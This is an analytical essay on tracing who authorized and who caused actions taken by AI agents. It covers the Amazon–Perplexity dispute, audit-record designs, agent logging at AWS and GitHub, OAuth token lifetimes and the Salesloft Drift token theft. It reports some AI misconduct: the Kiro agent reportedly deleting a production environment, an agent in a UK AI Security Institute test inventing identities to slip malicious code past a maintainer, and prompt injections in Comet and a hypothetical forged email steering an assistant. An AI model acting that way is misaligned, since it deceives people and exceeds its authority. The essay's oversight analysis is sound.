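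The agent's design may determine who is accessing Amazon's computers. If Maya's vendor copied her cookie and contacted Amazon from its own data centre, the vendor might well be the one doing so. WSGR advises companies that run agents to avoid such direct connections. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, thinks the decision could give developers a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. Services find these agents the hardest to tell from their users, so the ruling may make attribution harder.

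Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says that what Perplexity told the judges was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August decision relied on a detailed account of which computers communicate with which, so an error in that account could matter a lot.

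The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon presumably recognized it some other way. Constantin observes that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law in both disputes.

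As of late September, no injunction kept Comet off Amazon, but the lawsuit was continuing. The move to contract law also shifts some of the risk to users, because they accepted Amazon's conditions. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. Someone like Maya is probably more likely to lose her account than to be sued.

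### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Amazon's argument for disclosure also applies to other businesses. Constantin reports that an Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that applications that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. The spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. If agents had to identify themselves, a shop could investigate a disputed order more easily and contact the agent's vendor about a malfunction.

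A shop also has a security reason to want to know whether an agent is controlling a session. Amazon's complaint cites vulnerabilities that researchers at Brave Software and LayerX found in Comet between August and October 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that attackers could use hidden instructions to steal credentials and other sensitive data. A shop that knew which sessions Comet controlled could have restricted them until Perplexity fixed the flaws.

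The main argument against compulsory disclosure is that a service can use it to exclude agents its customers want. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to this, concluding that an injunction would impair consumer choice. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity has accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition so it can promote its own AI tools and show users more ads.

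Amazon has an interest in the outcome. It has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested Buy For Me, a feature that buys products from other companies' websites. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reported that in August 2025 Amazon also updated the file listing which pages bots should avoid, to exclude bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. One of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalization on its shopping pages, though some customers might consider that an advantage.

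Disclosure could also harm people with no commercial stake. Someone who can't use a mouse, or who struggles with a crowded checkout page, might depend on an agent to shop at all. If the shop blocks agents that identify themselves, that customer has to hide the agent, go without, or explain a disability to get an exception. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that journalists and researchers use browser extensions and other automated tools to study platforms, often through accounts that users voluntarily share with them. And if disclosure required an identifier for each agent, services could use that identifier to track the person using the agent.

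Much of the disagreement is about whether a service may refuse an agent that has identified itself. A narrower rule could require an agent to disclose that it is software, and who operates it, when it buys, cancels or submits something, but not while it reads a page. It could also forbid a shop from rejecting an agent merely because a competitor makes it. The supplier would get most of what it needs to investigate Maya's cancellation, and Maya could still choose her assistant. Someone would still have to distinguish security reasons for blocking an agent from commercial ones, and Amazon's objections to Muse include both.

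Even a well-designed rule would work only when vendors follow it. Malicious software would still pose as a person, and a legitimate agent with a fault in its disclosure code would also look like one. An investigator who found an unlabeled cancellation therefore still couldn't conclude that Maya had clicked the button herself.

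## Recording an action so that it can be attributed later

Suppose the mail service takes both names from the token and logs them with the September email. An investigator then knows whose authority the email used and which software sent it, but not what prompted it, because the token was issued before the email was sent. Somebody has to record the cause as the work happens.

### What to write down

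A policy shows what an agent may do, not what it did. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, lists the evidence that would fill this gap. For Maya's email, it would include:

- the assistant's identity, its human owner and the credentials it used
- the permissions in force at 09:14, which may differ from those an administrator set when installing the assistant
- the decision to allow the email, with the version of the policy behind it and any human approval
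- what the assistant read beforehand, where each item came from and when it arrived
- something that links all of this to the email

The investigator also needs the email itself, or at least a hash of it. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. If anyone changes the text, the fingerprint no longer matches.)

Goli wants a policy layer outside the model to make and record the decision to allow an action, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. That is feasible, but recording whether a particular input influenced the agent, which Goli also asks for, is much harder. The program around the model can log that the assistant opened a message at 09:11, but it can't determine which sentence in that message, if any, led to the cancellation.

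The records also have to be kept long enough for someone to investigate. In one of Goli's examples, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and nobody notified the agency responsible until 10 September, 84 days later. If the agency had deleted its logs after 60 days, it would have had no logs of the access left to check. Goli asks for far less evidence from an agent that summarizes public documents than from one that can send messages or move money.

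### Why each party should keep its own record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft by engineers at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, contains the most developed design for such records. In this design, the user, the agent and the service each record their own part, because each has information the others lack. Maya's side has what she asked for and approved, the assistant's side has what it read and which steps it took, and the mail service has the request it received.

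In the main consumer example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Any of the three agents could have made the mistake. Without linked records, the user can't tell which company owes the refund.

Separate records also allow cross-checking. If the assistant's record shows that it saved a draft at 09:14 but the mail service's record shows that it sent a message, the investigator should generally rely on the mail service's record. Kühlewind and Birkholz require a service to record the request as it observed it, not as the agent reported it.

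The user's part is the weakest, because Maya doesn't log her own conversations. The app she types in would have to log them, and the vendor makes that app. So the vendor would produce two of the three sets of records, and it has an interest in the result.

### Four kinds of record and a shared thread

The design has four types of record:

| Type | What it captures | Example from Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
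| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Maya asks the assistant to do something |
| Action | A request at the point where it took effect | The mail service sends the email |
| Delegation | Who gave which authority to whom, and with what limits | The assistant lets its helper write to suppliers until 09:30 |
| Authorization transition | A change in permission, with the old state, the new state, the trigger and the party responsible | Maya approves the grant on 12 January |

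An audit context connects the records using a trace ID, which stays the same for the whole job, and a parent ID, which points to the previous event. Programs would pass this context with their requests, either in HTTP headers or inside the access token. An investigator could then start from the email and follow the parent IDs backwards through all three organizations' records.

Authorization transitions matter most for an agent with long-lived access. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat permission as changing over time, so an investigator can replay the transitions in order and work out what the assistant was allowed to do at any moment. For Maya, the replay would begin in January and include any later approval that widened the grant and any restriction that narrowed it.

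The draft's sample token doesn't match its text. The text puts the user in the "sub" claim and the chain of agents in "act", but the sample puts the agent in "sub" and has no "act" claim. The draft describes its field names and formats as placeholders, but a mail service could still easily misread tokens copied from the sample.

### Attestation and transparency logs

A linked set of records can still be false, so the design offers two optional kinds of protection. One is attestation, which is evidence about where a record came from. In its weakest form, the agent or service signs its own record, while in its strongest, a separate verifier checks evidence about which program produced the record and how that program was configured at the time.

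A transparency log is a list that allows additions but not changes. Whoever submits a record gets a receipt, and can't later deny that the record existed or pass off a different version as the original.

Suppose that in October the vendor edits its record of 9 September so that Maya appears to have typed the instruction. If it registered the original that day, the hash in the transparency log won't match the edited version. But if the vendor wrote and registered the false version on 9 September, the hash will match the false record. Attestation might help by showing that the vendor's usual recording software was running, although that software could still have missed a message the assistant read.

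Kühlewind and Birkholz don't want auditors to rely on a single verifier or log. An organization that worries about a corrupt log should register its records with several logs and check that they agree. This would be excessive for the cancellation of one office order, but may be reasonable for an agent that makes bank payments.

### The proposal's route through the IETF

Kühlewind and Birkholz published the first version in May 2026 and proposed a new IETF working group called AUDIT. Working groups usually start with a request for a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes as an initial discussion of a topic. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), the request for this session, argued that existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of what happens but don't connect a user's intent to the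 resulting actions. Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined as a third proponent.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's document history gives no reason. The request lists technical overlap with six existing groups, including OAuth and WIMSE, so participants could reasonably have asked whether the work needed its own group. Kühlewind and Birkholz answer that they are combining what those groups have built, and that the new part is the records and the links between them.

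Kieran Sweeney, whose company is building a delegation product for consumer agents, raised a different objection on the OAuth mailing list in May. The proposed charter works well for services that use OAuth, but an agent that shops for someone will often use websites where the only credential is a session cookie. Sweeney asked for a form of receipt that doesn't depend on OAuth, and for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key. The gap is serious because if the assistant cancels an order by clicking a button in Maya's browser, there is no token to carry the audit context.

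A session took place in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allotted 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter. Speakers were scheduled to present uses for ordinary consumers, for companies setting up cloud systems, and for auditing audio and text. On 1 December, Flanagan wrote about the meeting and mentioned the session, but reported no decision from it. The architecture is still an individual draft. It was last revised on 7 September and will expire in March 2027 unless someone renews it.

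### What AWS and GitHub log now

Companies that run agents today have to use whatever fields their suppliers provide. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the CloudTrail service logs requests made in a customer's account. AWS also runs an MCP server that lets agents call more than 15,000 AWS functions. According to the AWS security blog, two new labels, aws:ViaAWSMCPService and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP, let customers set different rules for AI actions and direct human ones. An AWS workshop teaches customers to tell the two apart by looking for the CalledViaAWSMCP marker in CloudTrail events.

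The marker shows which route a request took. An agent that runs AWS commands in a developer's terminal with the developer's keys doesn't go through that server, so its requests presumably lack the marker. The marker is therefore good evidence that an agent made a request, but its absence is little evidence that a person did.

According to AWS's documentation, when a customer gives a product provider temporary delegated access, CloudTrail records the provider's AWS account number in a second field, invokedByDelegate. If Maya's vendor used this kind of access, the field would identify the vendor but not the copy of the assistant that acted.

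A log can also fail to identify the person who made a request. Ellin (2026), in *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to list the company's storage. CloudTrail records the request under a name such as agentcore-bot, without the user's identity. Ellin's employer, Teleport, sells a remedy for this, but any shared service account creates the same problem.

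GitHub, where developers store and review code, comes closer to recording both parties. GitHub's *Agentic audit log events* documents four main fields:

- action is what the agent did, such as pull_request.create
- actor_is_agent marks the actor as an AI agent
- agent_session_id links the event to a particular session, if it came from one
- user is the person who initiated the event

In these events, actor_is_agent is always "true", so it labels only activity that GitHub already recognizes as an agent's. An event without the label could still come from an agent that used a developer's own token. For those events, an investigator would have to work from fields such as token_id, token_scopes and user_agent, which appear in GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*.

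GitHub also labels each commit its Copilot coding agent makes, listing Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit has also included a link, called Agent-Logs-Url, to the full session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). This lets reviewers find out why Copilot made a change more directly than most other products do.

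Prompts are the main gap in the audit log. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* points out that the log omits prompts a user sends to Copilot locally. In July 2026, GitHub announced a separate feed of prompts, responses and tool calls in *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*. An administrator has to turn the feed on, so a company that enables it only after an incident may have no prompts from that incident.

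How long records are kept also matters. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a view of agent activity over the last 180 days. If Maya's mail service kept its records that long, an investigator on 9 September could look back only to 13 March, and the record of her 12 January approval would already be gone.

### Maya's email, reconstructed

Suppose that Maya's mail service, her authorization server and the assistant's vendor had all adopted the AUDIT design. The investigator might collect these records:

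| Time | Who wrote it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Authorization server | Maya grants the assistant access to her mail and calendar |
| 9 September, 09:00 | Authorization server | It issues assistant-4821 a token for mail.send, valid until 10:00 |
| 09:11 | The vendor's platform | Interaction int-311, a text that the assistant received |
| 09:12 | The vendor's platform | The assistant drafts an email cancelling order 1187 |
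| 09:14 | Mail service | Action act-458, the email to the supplier |

The last record, in the draft's format, might read:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-458",
  "trace_id": "trace-6e1",
  "parent_id": "int-311",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-09T09:14:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "assistant-4821@vendor.example" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "maya@company.example" },
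  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "mail.example",
    "operation": "send_message"
  },
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["mail.send"],
    "expires_at": "2026-09-09T10:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The investigator can answer the questions about authority and software from this one record. The January record contains the grant and its date. To find the cause, the investigator follows parent_id to int-311 and reads what the assistant received.

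That step may be wrong, because the mail service observed the email directly but copied the parent ID from the assistant's request and could not check it. If the assistant had read six messages that morning, the program around the model had to pick one of them as the parent, and it may have picked the last one. The investigator should therefore read everything in the session, not just int-311.

What int-311 contains can change the finding completely.

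If Maya typed "cancel order 1187", she made the decision and the assistant carried it out. This is the simplest case, and the only one in which "Maya cancelled the order" is roughly right.

If Maya approved a draft, the vendor's platform should also have a record, at 09:13, with a hash of the exact text on her screen. If that hash matches the email, she agreed to this cancellation, even though the assistant came up with it. Otherwise, something changed the email after she agreed. The time between the draft and her approval is also worth checking, since people who receive many such requests tend to approve them by reflex.

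Maya might instead have set a general rule in January, such as "cancel any order that is more than two weeks late". Int-311 might then be a routine delivery update, and the investigator would have to find the rule in an interaction record from January. The investigator would also need the delivery date the assistant used to conclude that order 1187 was more than two weeks late on 9 September, and the source of that date. If Maya and the supplier had agreed on a later date by phone, the rule was fine but the assistant applied it using the wrong date.

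In the last case, int-311 is an email in which a stranger posing as Maya's colleague asks the assistant to cancel the order. The trace contains nothing from Maya. The assistant used her authority to cancel the order, but she did not decide to cancel it.

Even then, finding a forged email doesn't prove that it caused the cancellation. The investigator could test this by rerunning the session, say twenty times with the forged email and twenty times without. If the assistant cancelled the order in eighteen of the first twenty runs and in none of the others, the email almost certainly caused it. This works only if the vendor can still run the same model with the same instructions, stored notes and inbox. Few vendors are likely to keep all of that for long, so the investigator should run the test early.

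### Why "human or agent" is the wrong field

Many logs could include one extra field that labels each action as human or agent. In Maya's case, the field would contain "agent" all four times, because the assistant always sent the email.

| What happened | Who proposed cancelling | Who decided on order 1187 | Who sent the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya typed the instruction | Maya | Maya | The assistant |
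| Maya approved a draft | The assistant | Maya | The assistant |
| Maya set a rule in January | Maya, in general terms | The assistant | The assistant |
| The assistant followed a forged email | A stranger | The assistant | The assistant |

Labelling the action by who made the decision is no better. The first two cases would be labelled "human" and the last two "agent". This puts a rule Maya deliberately set in the same category as a stranger's forgery, though her employer would want to treat the two very differently.

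A better record has a separate field for each column and allows "unknown" as a value. Two names alone are not enough. On GitHub, the same co-author mark covers a developer who specified every line of a change and one who typed "fix the login bug" and left the rest to the agent. A reader can tell these cases apart by following the link to the session log.

### The Kiro dispute

An incident at AWS shows why the missing columns matter. In December 2025, an interruption to part of AWS reportedly lasted 13 hours and affected a tool customers use to examine their costs. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called the incident user error, saying that misconfigured access controls had given an engineer broader permissions than intended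 and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Amazon's explains why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper's concerns who or what chose it. Calling the incident "user error" or "AI error" makes the same either-or choice as the human-or-agent field, even though a person set the permissions and a program may have chosen the action.

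Several records would go a long way towards settling it:

- **The engineer's instruction to Kiro.** An engineer who asked for a small repair is in a different position from one who asked for a rebuild.
- **Kiro's proposed steps, and any approval.** These would show whether the engineer saw the deletion coming and agreed to it.
- **The service's own entry for the deletion.** It would identify the role and the credentials behind the command.
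- **The history of that role's permissions.** It would show who made them too broad, and when.

Amazon's label of "user error" is fair if the engineer approved a screen that plainly described the deletion. If Kiro received a modest request and deleted the environment without asking, the faulty permissions explain why nothing stopped it, but the label leaves out Kiro's decision to delete. It would also matter whether engineers with the same permissions had worked by hand for years without deleting anything. Records of all this would be internal to Amazon, so people outside the company have to choose between its account and that of the newspaper's sources.

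### When the records are wrong

An agent's explanation of its own action is a lead to check against the records. If the investigator asks the assistant why it cancelled the order, it will write a fluent answer based on whatever is in its context when asked, and that answer may have little to do with what happened at 09:14.

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody should trust the agent. An agent's own log can contain useful information, but it can't prove anything to a third party. At a minimum, the program around the model should write the log and store it where the model's tools can't reach it.

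An agent can also create misleading evidence in other people's systems. Goli describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. In the project's history, comments from those identities would have looked like the opinions of separate people, and the website's log would have recorded them under the false names.

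People can tamper with logs too, and transparency logs protect only the records that someone registers, so a vendor can hide an embarrassing record by never registering it. Parent IDs help reveal such omissions. If the mail service has a record of an action whose parent is int-311 and the vendor can't produce int-311, the investigator knows that a record is missing and whom to ask about it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't solve three problems: a hostile service that refuses to record what happened, collusion among operators in every role, and the alignment of the model behind the agent. Collusion requires fewer people when one company has several roles. The draft allows the software that hosts an agent to also act as its recorder, which is cheaper and easier to set up. In Maya's case, the vendor would then run the assistant, the app and the audit store, and only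 the mail service could contradict the vendor.

### The privacy cost

Finding out whether a forged email prompted the cancellation requires keeping that email, and probably everything else the assistant read that morning. Those records could include a colleague's medical news, a salary negotiation and Maya's complaints about her manager. If her employer can read the feed of prompts, a system meant to protect her from blame for the assistant's actions also lets the employer monitor her work.

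Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to limit this. A transparency log can hold only a hash of a conversation, while the text is stored somewhere more private. Whoever keeps the records can encrypt sensitive ones so that only a particular auditor can open them. At the boundary between two companies, an opaque identifier can replace the list of everyone who took part, and the company where the work began keeps the record of what the identifier stands for.

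None of these is complete. Even when the log contains only a hash, the entry shows that an interaction took place at a certain time. A trace ID shared by several services lets them connect Maya's activities and estimate the size of the job. Short texts can also be guessed from their hashes. If her approval is recorded as a hash of "yes", anyone can hash "yes" and compare the two, unless the program adds a random value before hashing.

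Hashes make it easier to delete text. The vendor could erase the text of an ordinary conversation after 90 days and keep the hash. If Maya had saved her own copy, she could still prove that it was genuine. But the text of a standing instruction should be kept for as long as the instruction is in force, plus however long people might reasonably take to notice that something went wrong. If the vendor had erased Maya's January rule in April while the assistant went on following it, by September the assistant would have been acting on an instruction that nobody could produce.

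## How long a standing grant lasts, and who remembers it

Unlike a deleted instruction, Maya's January grant remains in effect for as long as the authorization server accepts the assistant's refresh token. By 9 September, the server had been accepting that token or its replacements for 240 days. According to *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), OAuth 2.0 has no binding rules on when refresh tokens expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting". Each provider therefore decides how long a grant made with one click lasts.

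### Two clocks

Google's access tokens usually last an hour, so an assistant that ran continuously would have used about 5,760 of them by September.

Watson, who works at Google, stresses that these renewals don't extend the user's permission. Two separate clocks can stop them:

- The timeout limits how long the software may hold a refresh token without using it.
- The authorization expiry limits how long the user's permission lasts, however often the software uses it.

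Suppose the server requires a refresh at least every 7 days and Maya has allowed 10 days of access. In Watson's example, the clocks would then read:

| When the assistant gets or refreshes a token | Timeout | Permission left |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 7 days | 10 days |
| Day 2 | 7 days | 8 days |
| Day 7 | 3 days | 3 days |

On day 7 the timeout drops to 3 days because Watson doesn't allow a refresh token to outlast the permission behind it. If the assistant had first tried to refresh on day 8, the server would have refused, even though Maya's permission had two days left.

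With a ten-day limit, the assistant would have lost access on 22 January even if it had refreshed every hour. Without that limit, only the timeout applies, and every refresh restarts it. Watson's draft, which the OAuth group has taken up, would have servers report both the limit and the timeout so an app could warn its user before access ran out. But a server that never ends a permission can comply by leaving out the limit.

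### Why disuse rules miss agents

ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, describes three ways to set a token's lifetime. With fixed expiration, the token stops working a set time after the server issues it. With rolling expiration, each use extends the token's life. With no expiration, the token works until someone revokes it.

Rolling expiration ends access after a period of disuse, which assumes that people stop using software they no longer want. That is reasonable for a budgeting app that does nothing until its owner opens it. But an agent that checks for mail every hour uses its token whether or not anyone is paying attention. If Maya forgot about the assistant in February, a six-month disuse rule would never end its access, because the token would never go unused for more than an hour.

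Companies also build automation just to satisfy these rules. After Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records, tightened its limits on idle connections, the workflow company Nintex suggested that customers schedule a job to perform some Salesforce action about every 25 days. This is sensible advice for someone whose invoices depend on the connection, but it means that a recent use may show only that the job is still running.

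Fixed expiration ends even a busy agent's access. In June 2026, Spotify's *Introducing refresh token expiration* announced that refresh tokens would last six months from the user's original authorization, and that refreshing would not extend that period. Under the same rule, Maya's assistant would have lost access on about 12 July and could not have sent the September email unless she had signed in again. Spotify wants access to stay "relevant and intentional", but the permissions a user approved earlier carry over if the app asks for the same ones, so a user could sign in again without giving them much thought.

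Google lets people limit access to 30 or 180 days in some cases, according to its help pages. With the longer option, Maya's permission would have ended on 11 July. Limits are also becoming more common among business services. Zendesk's refresh tokens last 30 days by default for clients created after April 2026, and Intuit's will start to expire in February 2027.

People easily confuse rotation with expiry. In rotation, the server replaces the refresh token each time the software uses it, but the permission continues. If a thief has copied the token, either the thief or the real software will eventually present a token that no longer works, and the failure can alert the software's operator.

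### What five providers do

The limits below come mainly from the providers' own documentation, including GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* and *Refreshing user access tokens*, Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, and Slack's *Using token rotation*. The description of Google's six-month rule comes from Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), which summarizes Google's documentation.

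| Provider | Stated lifetime | What ends an idle connection | What happens if an agent uses it daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Access token usually 1 hour; refresh token 7 days for most apps still in testing | Six months without use | It continues, once the app is out of testing |
| Microsoft | Refresh token 90 days for most apps, 24 hours for single-page web apps | The refresh token's expiry | It continues for most apps, because each use brings a new refresh token |
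| GitHub, GitHub Apps | Access token 8 hours by default; refresh token 6 months | The refresh token's expiry | It continues, because each refresh brings a new refresh token |
| GitHub, OAuth apps | No fixed lifetime listed | One year without use | It continues |
| Salesforce | Refresh token valid until revoked, by default | 30 days without use, for many partner apps | It continues |
| Slack | Access token 12 hours with rotation, unlimited without | No disuse limit listed | It continues |

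For an ordinary agent hosted on its vendor's servers, none of the five has a default limit that would have forced Maya to decide again by September.

*Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) lists Microsoft's 90 days as a limit on inactivity and gives the maximum age as "until-revoked". This is consistent with Microsoft's current documentation, under which a refresh token replaces itself at every use. Single-page apps, which run inside one web page, are the exception. Their replacement tokens inherit the original 24-hour deadline, so the app has to return to the sign-in page every day, though the user usually sees only the page reload.

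Salesforce leaves more to its customers. An older page of its documentation lists "valid until revoked" as the default for refresh tokens, and Elements.cloud's *Setting Salesforce OAuth Refresh token policy* gives the same default for that company's app. In *Use the Default Connected App Securely*, Salesforce recommends that refresh tokens expire within 90 days. The 30-day disuse limit became compulsory on 11 May 2026 for partners' apps that more than two customers use in production. That requirement would not cover an agent that Maya's company built for itself.

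Some connections end by accident. Google allows 100 refresh tokens per account for each client, and creating another silently invalidates the oldest. GitHub's limit is ten tokens for the same user, app and scopes. An assistant that made a new connection for every session could eventually cut off one of its own earlier sessions, so an investigator who finds that a token stopped working can't assume that the user revoked it.

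### Password changes, deleted apps and departures

People often change a password to shut someone out, but this doesn't always cut off an agent. When a password changes, Google revokes refresh tokens that include Gmail permissions. If Maya had changed her Google password in June, and one token covered both her mail and her calendar, the assistant would have lost access to both. A calendar-only assistant would presumably have kept working. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* also lists an exception for programs built on Apps Script, the company's automation tool, even if they read mail.

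At Microsoft, the effect of a password change depends on where the software runs. A program on a vendor's server can usually keep a secret, which makes it a "confidential client". Such a client's refresh token stays valid when users change their own passwords. It also stays valid when an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, but a reset in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center revokes it. Maya could therefore change her password and believe she had disconnected the assistant, with no sign that she hadn't. To stop it from renewing its access, she or an administrator would have to revoke her refresh tokens explicitly.

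GitHub's list of reasons for a token to stop working doesn't include a password change at all.

Removing the app's authorization is more reliable. At Google this immediately invalidates all of the app's tokens, according to Nango, a company that builds software integrations. GitHub does the same, and uninstalling a Slack app revokes every token of that installation. An administrator who revokes only the token that appeared in a log may not stop the app, though. If a Slack app uses token rotation, it stays installed after a single token is revoked, and people can still generate new tokens for it.

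When someone leaves a company that uses Slack, an administrator normally deactivates their account. Slack then revokes their API tokens, but some of the apps they installed keep working, including bots and incoming webhooks (addresses to which outside programs can post messages). If Maya had a guest account in a partner company's Microsoft system, her own company would have to revoke her refresh tokens because the partner couldn't.

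### One approval for a whole company

Maya clicked "approve" herself, but in many workplaces an administrator approves an app once for everyone. That approval might cover a buyer who joined in June, five months later. The buyer never saw a consent screen, may not know that the assistant can read the mailbox, and may have no way to withdraw the permission themselves. If the administrator has since left, the company may have nobody who remembers why the app was approved.

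In Slack, for example, a user token lets an app act as one member, while a bot token lets it act under its own name. Ussery (2026), in *Bot and user tokens explained*, recommends bot tokens for most purposes because they stay active for the workspace regardless of who installed the app. An app built entirely on user tokens breaks when the user's account closes.

But the breakage that Ussery wants to avoid is also a crude safeguard, because when the employee who wanted an automation leaves and it fails, somebody has to decide whether to set it up again. If a bot keeps running after its installer leaves, the company needs another way to prompt that decision, such as naming an owner for the bot and appointing a new one when that person leaves.

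An investigator who finds a company-wide grant should therefore record who approved it, for which employees, and whether the person named in the log had any part in the decision. "Maya authorized the assistant" would be false if an IT manager had approved it for the whole purchasing department.

### What people remember

The most detailed evidence on whether people remember their grants comes from *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022). The researchers first surveyed 432 Google users, 52% of whom remembered giving a third-party app access to their account. Then 214 of the participants returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read the list of connected apps from their Google settings. This let the researchers compare what people remembered with what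 they had approved.

Of the 95 participants who returned after answering "no" or "unsure" in the first survey, 52 did have a connected app.

Of the 214 participants, 143 had at least one such app. The researchers showed each of them up to three of their apps: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. A third couldn't recall authorizing at least one of the apps they saw, and 49% hadn't known that at least one had access to data in their Google account. They answered while looking at each app's name and details, so their recall would probably have been worse without prompting.

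The apps had held access for an average of 285 days, with a median of 142 days and a maximum of 2,519, or nearly seven years. Maya's 240-day-old grant would have been newer than average.

Participants in the study recalled authorizing 81% of the oldest apps and 74% of the newest. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people forget old grants first. The oldest apps may include many that people use all the time, while someone can approve a new one in a hurry and never think of it again.

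Among participants with connected apps, 56% said they rarely reviewed them and 24% said they never did. After seeing the list, 43% wanted to remove at least one app. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed this also ended its access to their Google account. When asked how often they would want to reapprove their apps, 59% of all participants chose once a year and 29% chose once a month.

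These figures come from participants who were younger than the general population, and Balash and colleagues warn that some may have overstated how much they remembered. The most common permission was for editing Google Play Games activity, and forgetting it matters much less than forgetting that a program can send mail.

There seems to be no comparable published measurement for AI agents' connected accounts. People may well remember an assistant they talk to every day better than a game they tried once, but they could still forget what it has access to. Maya might use the assistant every morning to plan her day and not remember giving it permission to send mail.

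In the study, the odds that participants wanted to keep an app were nearly six times as high if they had used it in the previous month, so showing when each app was last used might help people decide which ones to remove. One participant asked for two dates, one for when the person last used the app and another for when the app last used the person's data. For an agent that runs in the background, the second date is always recent. If the settings page shows only that date, an assistant Maya abandoned in February would still look active in September.

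### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, intruders used forgotten or at least unwatched access of this kind on a large scale. Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales and marketing, connects to customers' Salesforce systems through OAuth. A company that sets up this connection gives Drift continuing access to its records.

According to the law firm McDermott in *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that the intruders got into its development platform between March and June 2025, and that they stole the OAuth tokens linking Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

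*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's own account, describes how the intruders used the stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. They ran queries to count the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and others to retrieve user and case records. Afterwards they searched the stolen data for credentials that could let them into other systems: passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

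On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. IT Brew (2025) reported that Drift administrators had to reauthenticate the connection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*, Salesloft issued an alert that day but said little more until Google published its findings on 26 August.

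The campaign also affected customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce, although Salesloft had at first indicated that it didn't. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for a separate integration called Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Each connected service had issued its own tokens, so cutting Drift off from Salesforce didn't protect mailboxes at Google.

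Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers" in a statement that Redgem reproduced. Both could be accurate, since Google was counting organizations that might have lost data, and 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

The intruders appeared as Drift in the affected companies' logs. Larsen and colleagues advised companies to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", the account through which Drift reached Salesforce, and to review logins by the Drift app. The intruders had deleted their query jobs, but not the logs, so companies could still find out which queries had run.

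A company had to rely on circumstantial details to tell the intruders' queries from Drift's. Many of the requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. Some carried conspicuous program names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". Another name, "Salesforce-CLI/1.0", would have been easier to overlook because it resembled Salesforce's own command-line tool. Intruders who had copied Drift's usual program name and worked from an ordinary rented server might have been much harder to pick out.

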